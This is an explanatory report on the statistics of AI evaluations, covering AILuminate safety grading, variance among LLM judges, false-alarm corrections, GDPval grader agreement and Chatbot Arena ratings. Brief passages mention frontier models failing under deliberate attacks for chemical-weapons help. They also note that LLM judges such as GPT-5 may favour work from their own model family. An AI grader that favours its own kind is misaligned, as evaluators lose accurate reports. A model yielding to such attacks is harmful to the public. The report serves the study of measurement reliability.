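AILuminate, developed by the nonprofit MLCommons, tests whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. The first version (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*) has 24,000 English requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Half are for practice, and the other half, 1,000 per category, are kept secret for the official test. Each request is a single message, sometimes with a simple pretext such as a claim to be an AI-safety researcher. An ensemble of language models then grades whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules.

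AILuminate scores a system by the share of its answers that violate the rules. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 answers out of 12,000. The other grades depend on how the system's rate compares with that of a reference model, the weaker of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Very Good" means at most half the reference model's rate, "Good" between half and one and a half times, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" three times or more.

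MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades four of 15 systems from 2024 "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models also get "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but their defenses weaken under deliberate attack. Failures can be rare even then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing in one attempt when attackers seek help with chemical weapons.

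When nearly every answer is safe, a few answers decide the grade. Suppose the reference violates the rules 1% of the time, which is 10 answers per category. An equally safe system will give five or fewer violating answers, or 15 or more, about one time in seven, and so receive the wrong grade for that category. This calculation assumes a perfect grader, but Ghosh and colleagues consider grading errors the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate, ahead of the choice of requests and variation between runs.

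### Judges who dispute particular answers

Messing measured how much verdicts on AILuminate items vary. Each of the 141 items paired a hazardous request with one answer. Three general-purpose judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, eight times for each combination. The resulting 50,760 verdicts cost about $12. The judges judged 94% of the answers safe.

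The published variance split, on two scales of analysis, is:

| Source of variance | Probability scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree over particular answers | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Verdicts change on repetition | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Some answers in a category are less safe than others | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Some categories have less safe answers | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Wording matters more for some answers | 4.0% | 2.8% |
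| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

All three judges gave most answers the same verdict. They disagreed on a few borderline cases, over whether a refusal was adequate. When Messing removed each judge in turn, this disagreement still made up 33–45% of the variance, so no single erratic judge explains it.

The 44% depends on the scale. In the first column, a rise from 99% safe to 99.9% counts as 0.9 points. On the log-odds scale, the same rise equals one from 50% to 91%, so small disagreements about nearly safe answers count for much more. Only the top-ranked source keeps its place on both scales, although Messing writes that they all do. Variation between repetitions falls from second to fourth. The 44% therefore describes these judges on answers that are 94% safe, and it would change on a test with more failures.

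Messing also compared three groups of judges on 24 of the items. Disagreement over particular answers accounted for 24% of the variance with the original three judges, 28% with three open-weight models and 61% with three newer frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Messing concludes that the disagreement does not come from mixing strong and weak judges. But with so few items, one or two borderline answers could produce a difference this large between groups.

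### What more judges would buy

Messing's framework, called total evaluation error, applies generalizability theory to every choice in the grading process. It treats items, wordings and repetitions as samples from a larger supply, so their effects shrink with averaging. Temperature and the choice of judge are decisions by the evaluator, who should report how much they change the result. Once an experiment has measured each source of variance, a formula predicts the error of any other design. Leaving out temperature and hazard categories, it is

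variance of the average = item / items + wording / wordings + item-by-wording / (items × wordings) + item-by-judge / (items × judges) + wording-by-judge / (wordings × judges) + remaining variance / (items × wordings × judges × repetitions)

For the 141 items, the baseline is one judge, one wording and one verdict per answer. Using three judges and three wordings would require nine times as many verdicts and cut the standard error by 49%. The full experiment, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would require 120 times as many verdicts as the baseline and reduce the error by only another 3%.

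Wording contributes more to this gain than its share in the table suggests, because adding items doesn't average out the effect of wording. The same was true in Messing's MMLU experiment.

With three judges already in use, doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 17.8%, though one would expect a reduction closer to half. The likely reason is that Messing treats the 12 hazard categories as a random sample of possible hazards, and new items in the same categories do not reduce the error from sampling categories. An evaluator who cares only about these 12 categories would gain more from extra items.

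Disagreement between judges over particular answers matters most on small tests. With a 6% failure rate and one judge, Messing's 44% adds about 1.3 points to the standard error on 141 items but only 0.14 points on 12,000. On the full benchmark, differences in how often judges flag answers overall matter more, because adding items doesn't reduce them.

An evaluator can run a pilot to estimate the variances before paying for a large experiment. In Messing's study of political ideology, a pilot with 30 items and three wordings cost $16 and ranked the main sources of variance correctly, although it underestimated the variance of the average rating by about a quarter. A pilot for a safety test needs more items, because 30 answers with a 6% failure rate would include only about two failures.

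Adding judges does not correct mistakes that the judges share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks, none of them a safety test. The majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The paper then ranked items by signs of unreliability, such as verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. In the half that looked most reliable, the majority verdict was still wrong on 6% to 24% of items. Such a ranking can help decide which answers people should check, but it can't replace human checking.

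### Intervals that narrow around the wrong value

Messing's Chatbot Arena data showed that intervals based on one judge and one prompt become less reliable as items are added. To measure how much each omitted source of error contributes, Messing simulated evaluators who each picked one judge, one wording and one temperature at random. They calculated their intervals only from the spread of the verdicts. Their 95% intervals contained the true average 42% of the time with 20 items, but only 7% of the time with 2,000. Using three wordings and including their variance in the interval raised the figure to about 55%. Adding three judges raised it to about 85%, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended 95%.

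The simulation shows the mechanism but not how severe the problem is on AILuminate. Messing rescaled the variances from the ideology study so that judges, wordings and temperatures mattered about equally. The simulation also did not cover failure rates below 10%, which are typical of safety tests.

In a simple example closer to AILuminate, the true failure rate is 6%, but the judge's grades give 7% on average. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate 92% of the time with 141 items, 58% with 2,000 and 1% with 12,000.

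In Messing's ideology ratings, overall differences between judges made up only 1.7% of the variance but 73% of the noise that a developer could exploit by submitting ten versions of a model and publishing the best score. Doing this would raise the score by 0.26 points on a 1–5 scale. Using three judges instead of one would reduce this gain by 30%, and adding five wordings would bring the reduction to 46%.

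### False alarms among safe answers

A safety grader can miss an unsafe answer or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe one. Take two systems that fail on 1% and 0.5% of requests. With a perfect grader, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 4,700 answers per system. Now suppose that the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. In 10,000 answers, this is what it would report:

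| System | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% failures | 90 | 10 | 198 | 288 |
| 0.5% failures | 45 | 5 | 199 | 244 |

The first system gives unsafe answers twice as often as the second, but the grader flags its answers only 18% more often. Most of the flagged answers from both systems are safe. The gap between their rates shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.44, and the number of answers needed to detect it rises to about 21,000 per system.

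The smaller gap accounts for little of this increase. In the earlier example of systems at 70% and 73%, an imperfect grader did most of its damage by shrinking the gap. Here the false alarms more than triple the variance of the scores, because they vary at random and outnumber the real failures. Reducing them therefore helps far more than catching the last few failures:

| Failures caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Answers needed per system |
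|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4,700 |
| 100% | 2% | 17,400 |
| 90% | 2% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 6,700 |
| 70% | 0.2% | 9,200 |

An evaluation needs fewer than half as many answers with a grader that misses nearly a third of failures but rarely flags safe answers as with one that misses a tenth of failures and flags 2% of safe answers.

Ghosh and colleagues instead tuned AILuminate's ensemble to miss as few violations as possible. They checked it against the majority vote of three human raters per answer and found a high false-alarm rate. When they used the miss and false-alarm rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each score, a single system's range could span several grades.

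They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because the reference system's score contains the same bias. This is true if false alarms rise in proportion to real violations, because the grade depends on a ratio, but not if the grader flags a fixed share of safe answers. With the 2% grader above and a reference that fails 1% of the time, a system with half as many failures would score 0.85 times the reference instead of 0.5 and get "Good" instead of "Very Good". Even a perfectly safe system would get only "Good", because the grader would flag 2% of its answers, more than half of the reference's 2.88%.

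The real ensemble must raise fewer false alarms relative to the reference's score, since four systems earned "Very Good". But no system can reach "Excellent" unless the grader wrongly flags at most 0.1% of its safe answers. MLCommons keeps the models in the ensemble secret to prevent developers from using them to filter their systems' answers, so outsiders can't measure the ensemble's error rates.

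One remedy is to have people check every answer that the grader flags. If they catch all the false alarms, comparing the two systems in the example takes about 5,200 answers from each, only slightly more than with a perfect grader. People would have to read about 150 answers from the first system and 130 from the second. The reported rates would still be a tenth below the true rates, because nobody checks the failures that the grader missed.

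### Correcting the rate with a labeled sample

Evaluators can also correct the overall rate without checking each flagged answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a safety test it reads

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags. In the example, the grader flags 2.88% of the first system's answers, and (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) gives 1%, the correct value.

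The evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have labeled, and these estimates contain random error of their own. Write F for the flagged rate among n answers and T for the true failure rate. Write a for the false-alarm rate, measured on s safe answers, and c for the catch rate, measured on u unsafe ones. Then

variance = [F(1 − F) / n + (1 − T)² × a(1 − a) / s + T² × c(1 − c) / u] / (c − a)²

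The three terms in the brackets come from the test, the false-alarm rate, and the catch rate. Dividing by (c − a)² makes all three larger, especially if the grader is poor.

Suppose the grader judges 12,000 answers from the 1% system, and people label 1,000 of its answers at random, about 990 safe and 10 unsafe. The false-alarm rate then rests on about 20 wrongly flagged answers and contributes 86% of the variance. The possible estimates compare as follows:

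| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | 2.88% | ±0.30 |
| Grader's verdicts, corrected | 1.00% | ±1.06 |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 1.00% | ±0.62 |
| Human labels, adjusted by the grader (PPI++) | 1.00% | ±0.53 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true rate. The corrected interval contains the true rate and runs from about 0% to 2%, which is wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

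*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a general condition for when the corrected verdicts are more precise than the labels alone. If 1% of answers fail and the grader catches 90% of those failures, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.7% to meet the condition, even if it can judge unlimited answers. The correction works best when about half of the answers fail, so safety tests, where failures are rare, are among the hardest cases.

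Even with more balanced results, the condition is hard to meet. The paper tested seven LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the correction did not beat human labels alone for any of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, with intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

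The last method in the table, PPI++, makes better use of the labels. It starts with the failure rate that people found in the labeled sample. It then subtracts the grader's flagged rate on that sample from its flagged rate on the full test, and adds a fraction of the difference to the estimate. If the grader flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the full test, the estimate goes up. The fraction depends on how well the grader agrees with people. For a useless grader it falls to zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, 12,000 verdicts from the grader improve the estimate about as much as 340 extra human labels would.

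### Graders that err more on one system

To save labeling costs, an evaluator may estimate the grader's error rates once and apply them to every system. This works only if the grader has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose two systems both fail 1% of the time, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the first system's safe responses and 2.5% of the second's, perhaps because the second mentions the dangerous subject when it refuses. Correcting both scores with the first system's error rates gives estimated failure rates of 1% and 1.56%. If the first system were AILuminate's reference, the second would get "Fair" despite being equally safe.

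A half-point difference is also very hard to detect. Distinguishing a 2% false-alarm rate from 2.5% with 80% power takes about 13,800 hand-labeled safe answers per system. That is more answers than the whole official test contains, and an evaluator with that many labels would have little need for the grader.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a statistical model for finding such differences. The model predicts each score from the grader, the system and the combination of the two. The grader term captures whether an LLM judge is stricter than people overall, and the combined term captures whether it is stricter towards one system, for example because it prefers answers from its own model family. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data. On a real safety test, the method would need as many labels as any other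 comparison of error rates.

Fiedler recommends two checks on a grader. Its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate should be high for every system, and that number should be nearly the same across systems. The first check is a poor guide when failures are rare. It gives a higher score to the grader that needs 21,000 answers in the earlier table (0.88) than to the one that needs 9,200 (0.70).

Passing the second check doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison either. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy between the two systems, whose true scores were 0.3 points apart. But correcting the scores with the same error rates for both systems put the better system 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

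Separate labels for each system remove the need to assume equal error rates, but they require twice as much labeling for a pair. They also did not make the biology comparison reliable. With Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction with separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ identified the better system but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the real lead was 4.8 points. When a judge is this inaccurate, Fiedler advises evaluators to make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favorable result.

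## GDPval and Chatbot Arena: human graders who disagree

Evaluators usually check an LLM judge against human verdicts, but people also disagree about which of two answers is better. To deal with this, GDPval has professionals spend more than an hour on each comparison, while Chatbot Arena collects quick votes from anyone who visits its website.

### Blind comparisons of professional work

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to test how well AI systems do paid office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

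To grade a system, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and its reference files, then ranks unlabeled pieces of work, including the human's. The system's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or equals the human's. Graders could sometimes guess which system had produced a piece of work. For example, OpenAI's systems often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its name.

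The published scores cover a public subset of 220 tasks. Each system did every task three times, and three experts graded each result, giving 1,980 comparisons per system. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one system costs about $170,000.

In 2025, the best system on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with a person's work. The *GDPval* poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, put the top system at about 74%. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six systems met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two results are compatible because GDPval gives systems full instructions and compares their work with one person's instead of a fixed standard.

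### Agreement beyond chance

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the system's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automatic grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5.

Some of this agreement is luck. If two graders each toss a coin, they agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract this:

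corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement of 50% turns the experts' 70.8% agreement with each other into 0.42 and the automatic grader's 65.7% agreement with experts into 0.31. The automatic grader's agreement is 93% of the experts' before the correction and about 75% after it.

Graders agree by chance more often when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most on weak systems, and attribute this to those systems' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. That may be true, but raw agreement would be higher on weak systems even if their work were no easier to judge.

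GDPval reports only raw agreement, on the grounds that kappa and similar statistics are less suited to ordered scores. This reason is weak because weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores, and one of them is calculated from the same agreement measure GDPval uses.

An automatic grader could also agree with experts more often than the 70.8% at which they agree with each other. A grader that always gave the majority opinion would agree with a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time. It would reach 82% if experts split in the same proportion on every comparison, and 71% if they were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

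### Error or difference of opinion

GDPval's graders judge style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so some of their disagreement probably comes from different preferences rather than from errors such as overlooking a wrong total in a spreadsheet. Two experts who both notice everything can still disagree because one cares more about layout and the other about brevity.

In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI asked other experts how serious the failure was in comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged GPT-5's work better than the human's in about 23% of the ratings, acceptable but weaker in nearly half, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Many of the losses were therefore close calls on which competent professionals could reasonably differ.

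An evaluator can separate careless errors from settled preferences by asking the same experts to grade the same work again some weeks later. The errors would often change, while the preferences would recur. GDPval's published agreement figures combine the two.

How to interpret the average depends on why the graders disagree. If they make independent errors about a question with a correct answer, averaging brings the score closer to that answer. If they want different things, the average estimates the share of professionals who prefer the system's work, which is useful to know, but a client with unusual tastes could not rely on it.

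### What averaging graders buys

In a study that Messing analyzed, nine people read 50 answers about state institutions and judged which country each answer favored. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38), which Messing attributes to the question being subjective. When graders are interchangeable, alpha is roughly the reliability of a single grader.

The Spearman-Brown formula, with graders in the place of items, predicts the reliability of the nine coders' average:

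9 × 0.38 / (1 + 8 × 0.38) = 0.85

Messing reports the same figure. The match is not independent evidence for the formula, since the usual calculation for an average of nine uses the same ratings and nearly the same arithmetic. The table extends the formula to other numbers of graders and to GDPval's experts, using their corrected agreement of 0.42 as the reliability of one expert:

| Graders averaged | Messing's coders | GDPval's experts |
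|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A reliability of 0.85 means a second panel of nine similar coders would produce averages that correlate at about 0.85 with the first panel's. Both panels could still share a bias, for example if all the coders came from one of the countries in question.

Replacing a panel of graders also creates practical problems. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions graded by experts, warns that a different panel would give different scores. It also says that the researchers will probably lose access to the original experts, which would make it hard to add new systems without repeating the whole study. Ideally, a new panel would grade some of the old work along with the new, so that any difference in strictness between the panels shows up.

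### More graders or more tasks

For a fixed number of gradings, an evaluator can have several experts grade each task or spread the experts over more tasks. GDPval's agreement rate is enough for a rough calculation. Consider a system that wins half its comparisons, with no ties. Its verdicts have a total variance of 0.25. Two experts differ 29.2% of the time, and for win/loss verdicts the chance of differing is twice the grading variance, so the grading variance is 0.146. The other 0.104 comes from differences between pieces of work. If the system does each task once, the standard errors of its win rate on tasks like these are:

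| Tasks | Graders per task | Comparisons | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 | 3.4 |
| 220 | 3 | 660 | 2.6 |
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | 2.3 |
| 220 | Without limit | – | 2.2 |
| 660 | 1 | 660 | 1.9 |
| 1,320 | 1 | 1,320 | 1.4 |

One comparison on each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks would give a much steadier score than nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and would require a third fewer gradings. OpenAI's actual design gives a slightly steadier score than the one in the third row because the nine comparisons cover three separate attempts by the system, which also averages out some of the variance between runs.

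New tasks cost money, however. Balancing the two expenses gives

best number of graders per task = √((grading variance / variance between tasks) × (cost of a task / cost of a grading))

By the paper's estimates, the human work for one task costs $361 and one grading costs $86. At those costs, the formula gives 2.4 graders per task, so two or three would be about right for testing a single system. But OpenAI tested seven systems on the same tasks, which reduces the cost of a task to about $52 per system and the best number of graders to one. Reviewing the tasks adds to their cost, but even doubling the cost of a task would raise the best number of graders only to 1.3.

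An evaluator who wants a dependable verdict on each piece of work, for instance to train an automatic grader, still needs to average several graders' judgments. Measuring how much graders disagree also requires at least two graders on some of the tasks.

The calculation assumes that a different expert does each grading. If three people graded everything, each person's taste would affect hundreds of verdicts, and adding tasks would not average out these effects. Anand found the same problem with a single LLM judge, and the remedy is again to use more graders and have each one grade less.

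### Adding machine grades to human labels

Machine grades cost far less than an expert's time, and Anand found that LLM judges are more consistent with themselves than human experts are. But a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. Prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that includes PPI++, therefore starts from the human labels and uses the machine grades only to adjust for a labeled sample that happened to be unusually easy or hard. Because the sample is random, the adjustment averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased even if the machine grades are biased.

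Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can gain. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades, then even with unlimited machine grades, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the machine. For pass/fail grades, they proved that no other unbiased method can do better if it learns about the machine's errors only from the labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526.

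On GDPval, adding an automatic grader's judgments to expert comparisons would improve precision only slightly. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 if both prefer the system's work half the time. At that correlation, 100 expert comparisons combined with the grader's judgments would be about as precise as 111 expert comparisons alone. If the grader agreed with experts as often as they agree with each other, that figure would rise to only 121. Agreement was also lower than usual on work by OpenAI's stronger systems, possibly because the grader, GPT-5, favors work like its own. An evaluator would therefore need separate human labels for each system.

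Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge agrees with the correct grades no more often than the new system gets items right, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

An accurate judge can add little information when most of the answers it grades are correct. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. A judge that passed every answer would be just as accurate but would add no information. If the judge wrongly fails 50 good answers and wrongly passes 50 bad ones, its grades have a correlation of 0.44 with the correct grades, and 100 labels are worth 125 without the judge. In the best case at the same accuracy, the judge catches every bad answer and wrongly fails 100 good ones, which makes the 100 labels worth 180.

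Uncorrected grades from a judge weaker than the systems it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true/false questions correctly, and two better systems answer those 80 and some others correctly. The system with 85 correct answers matches the judge on 95 questions, so it scores higher than the system with 95 correct answers, which matches the judge on only 85. Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MMLU when they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key, which badly scrambled the order of the ten best systems.

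In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass/fail machine grades more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but still did not double the labels' value when the judge was weaker than the system it graded.

The limit does not apply when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can in principle quadruple the value of the labels. Evaluators can also choose which items people label. In Messing's study of the 50 answers, LLM verdicts agreed less often with the human majority on answers where they varied more between judges, prompts and temperatures (correlation −0.68). Having experts label more of these items, and weighting the results to compensate, would use their time better than having them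 label a random sample.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. If an evaluator has trustworthy limits on these rates from another source, such a method could gain more than Dorner and colleagues' bound allows, but wrong limits would bring the bias back.

### Explaining how human and machine graders differ

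Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without showing what the machine grader gets wrong. Dubois and colleagues describe a statistical model from the UK AI Security Institute that is meant to show those errors. *LLM judges on trial*, the institute's summary for general readers, presents the model as a way to assess the grader and the systems in one analysis.

For scores from 1 to 10, the model assumes that each answer has a position on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten scores. With two systems and two kinds of grader, the position is

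β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system + β₃ × grader × system

where "grader" is +1 for the LLM and −1 for the human, and "system" is +1 for one system and −1 for the other. A negative β₁ means a stricter LLM, β₂ compares the systems and β₃ captures favoritism. The analysis estimates the cutpoints too, so it need not assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. It is Bayesian, which means that it gives a range of plausible values for each number along with their probabilities.

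With several people and several LLM judges, the model can also estimate both how strict each grader is and whether LLMs as a group differ from people. Adding a term for each combination of grader and item helps distinguish consistent disagreement about particular items from noise, which a single agreement figure cannot do.

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader effect as negligible if it lies entirely within a small range around zero, commonly ±0.18 in log-odds. This range is too wide for comparing AI systems, because a shift of 0.18 would move a pass rate from 50% to 54.5%, more than many of the leads evaluators want to detect. An evaluator should base the range on the smallest gap that matters.

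### How votes become ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters any request, receives answers from two systems and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each system has a rating R, and on the site's scale the chance that system A beats system B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Chatbot Arena chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the site fixes the scale by giving one older system, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114.

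A gap of 10 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or a win rate of 51.4%. To detect it with 80% power, the difference from 50% must equal 2.80 standard errors, and the standard error for n decisive votes between the two systems is about 0.5 / √n. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × 0.25 / 0.0144² ≈ 9,500

The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Rating gap | Win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
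| 5 | 50.7% | 37,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |

These votes are all between the same two systems. The site also uses indirect evidence, such as how both systems did against a third. If the third system is about as strong as the other two, an indirect comparison takes four times as many votes in total, or about 38,000 for a 10-point gap. This is because the votes are split between two comparisons, and the errors of both add up.

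Nearly every vote in the Arena comes with its own request, so one person grades each item, which is the design the GDPval calculation supports. A visitor's vote is probably noisier than an expert's verdict, but averaging thousands of votes reduces the random error from both the voters and the choice of requests.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes an evaluator would have to delete to change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings. Among 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. Among 49,938 comparisons judged by an LLM, changing the leader required removing nine (about 0.02%).

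In both deleted votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker system, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence. If the model gives a system a 95% chance of winning, a win exceeds the expected score by only 0.05, while a loss falls short of it by 0.95, nearly twice the 0.5 shortfall from losing an even match.

The percentage makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would affect it most. Deleting two votes at random would rarely change it. The test mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied.

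Deleting a small share of the votes can reverse even a statistically significant lead. In a contest between two equal systems with 50,000 votes, wins minus losses has a standard deviation of √50,000, or about 224. A lead of 438 is therefore significant at the 5% level, but deleting 439 of the leader's wins, about 0.9% of the votes, would reverse it. With 3,000 votes, an equally significant lead would be 107, and reversing it would require deleting 108 wins, or 3.6% of the votes. The percentage needed to reverse an equally significant lead falls as votes accumulate.

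This makes it hard to compare evaluations by percentage. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human verdicts (2.7%) to change the leader on MT-Bench, and they suggest that expert graders and careful questions made it more robust. But MT-Bench also had fewer verdicts and only six systems, with GPT-4 ahead of an early Claude. The study's basketball results are another reason to doubt that explanation, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games (0.015%) changed the top team even though no voters were involved.

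### What more votes leave

Random votes make differences between systems harder to detect. If a tenth of voters choose without reading, the gap between each win rate and 50% shrinks by a tenth, and detecting a true 10-point rating gap takes about 11,700 decisive votes instead of 9,500. More votes can restore the lost statistical power, but the ratings will still be closer together than they should be.

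Deliberate manipulation is harder to outweigh. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top rankings. They also cite evidence that large developers tested several private versions of a system on the Arena and published only the best. With more votes, luck has less effect on which version comes out best, but the developer can still choose the one that best suits the voters' tastes.

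Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure voters' tastes. Visitors choose the requests, and common topics include poems and film recommendations, where preferences differ and there may be no better answer. On legal or medical questions, many voters can't tell whether a confident answer is correct. If most of them prefer the more polished answer, more votes from the same people make that system's lead more certain, even if an expert who spent an hour checking both answers would choose the other.
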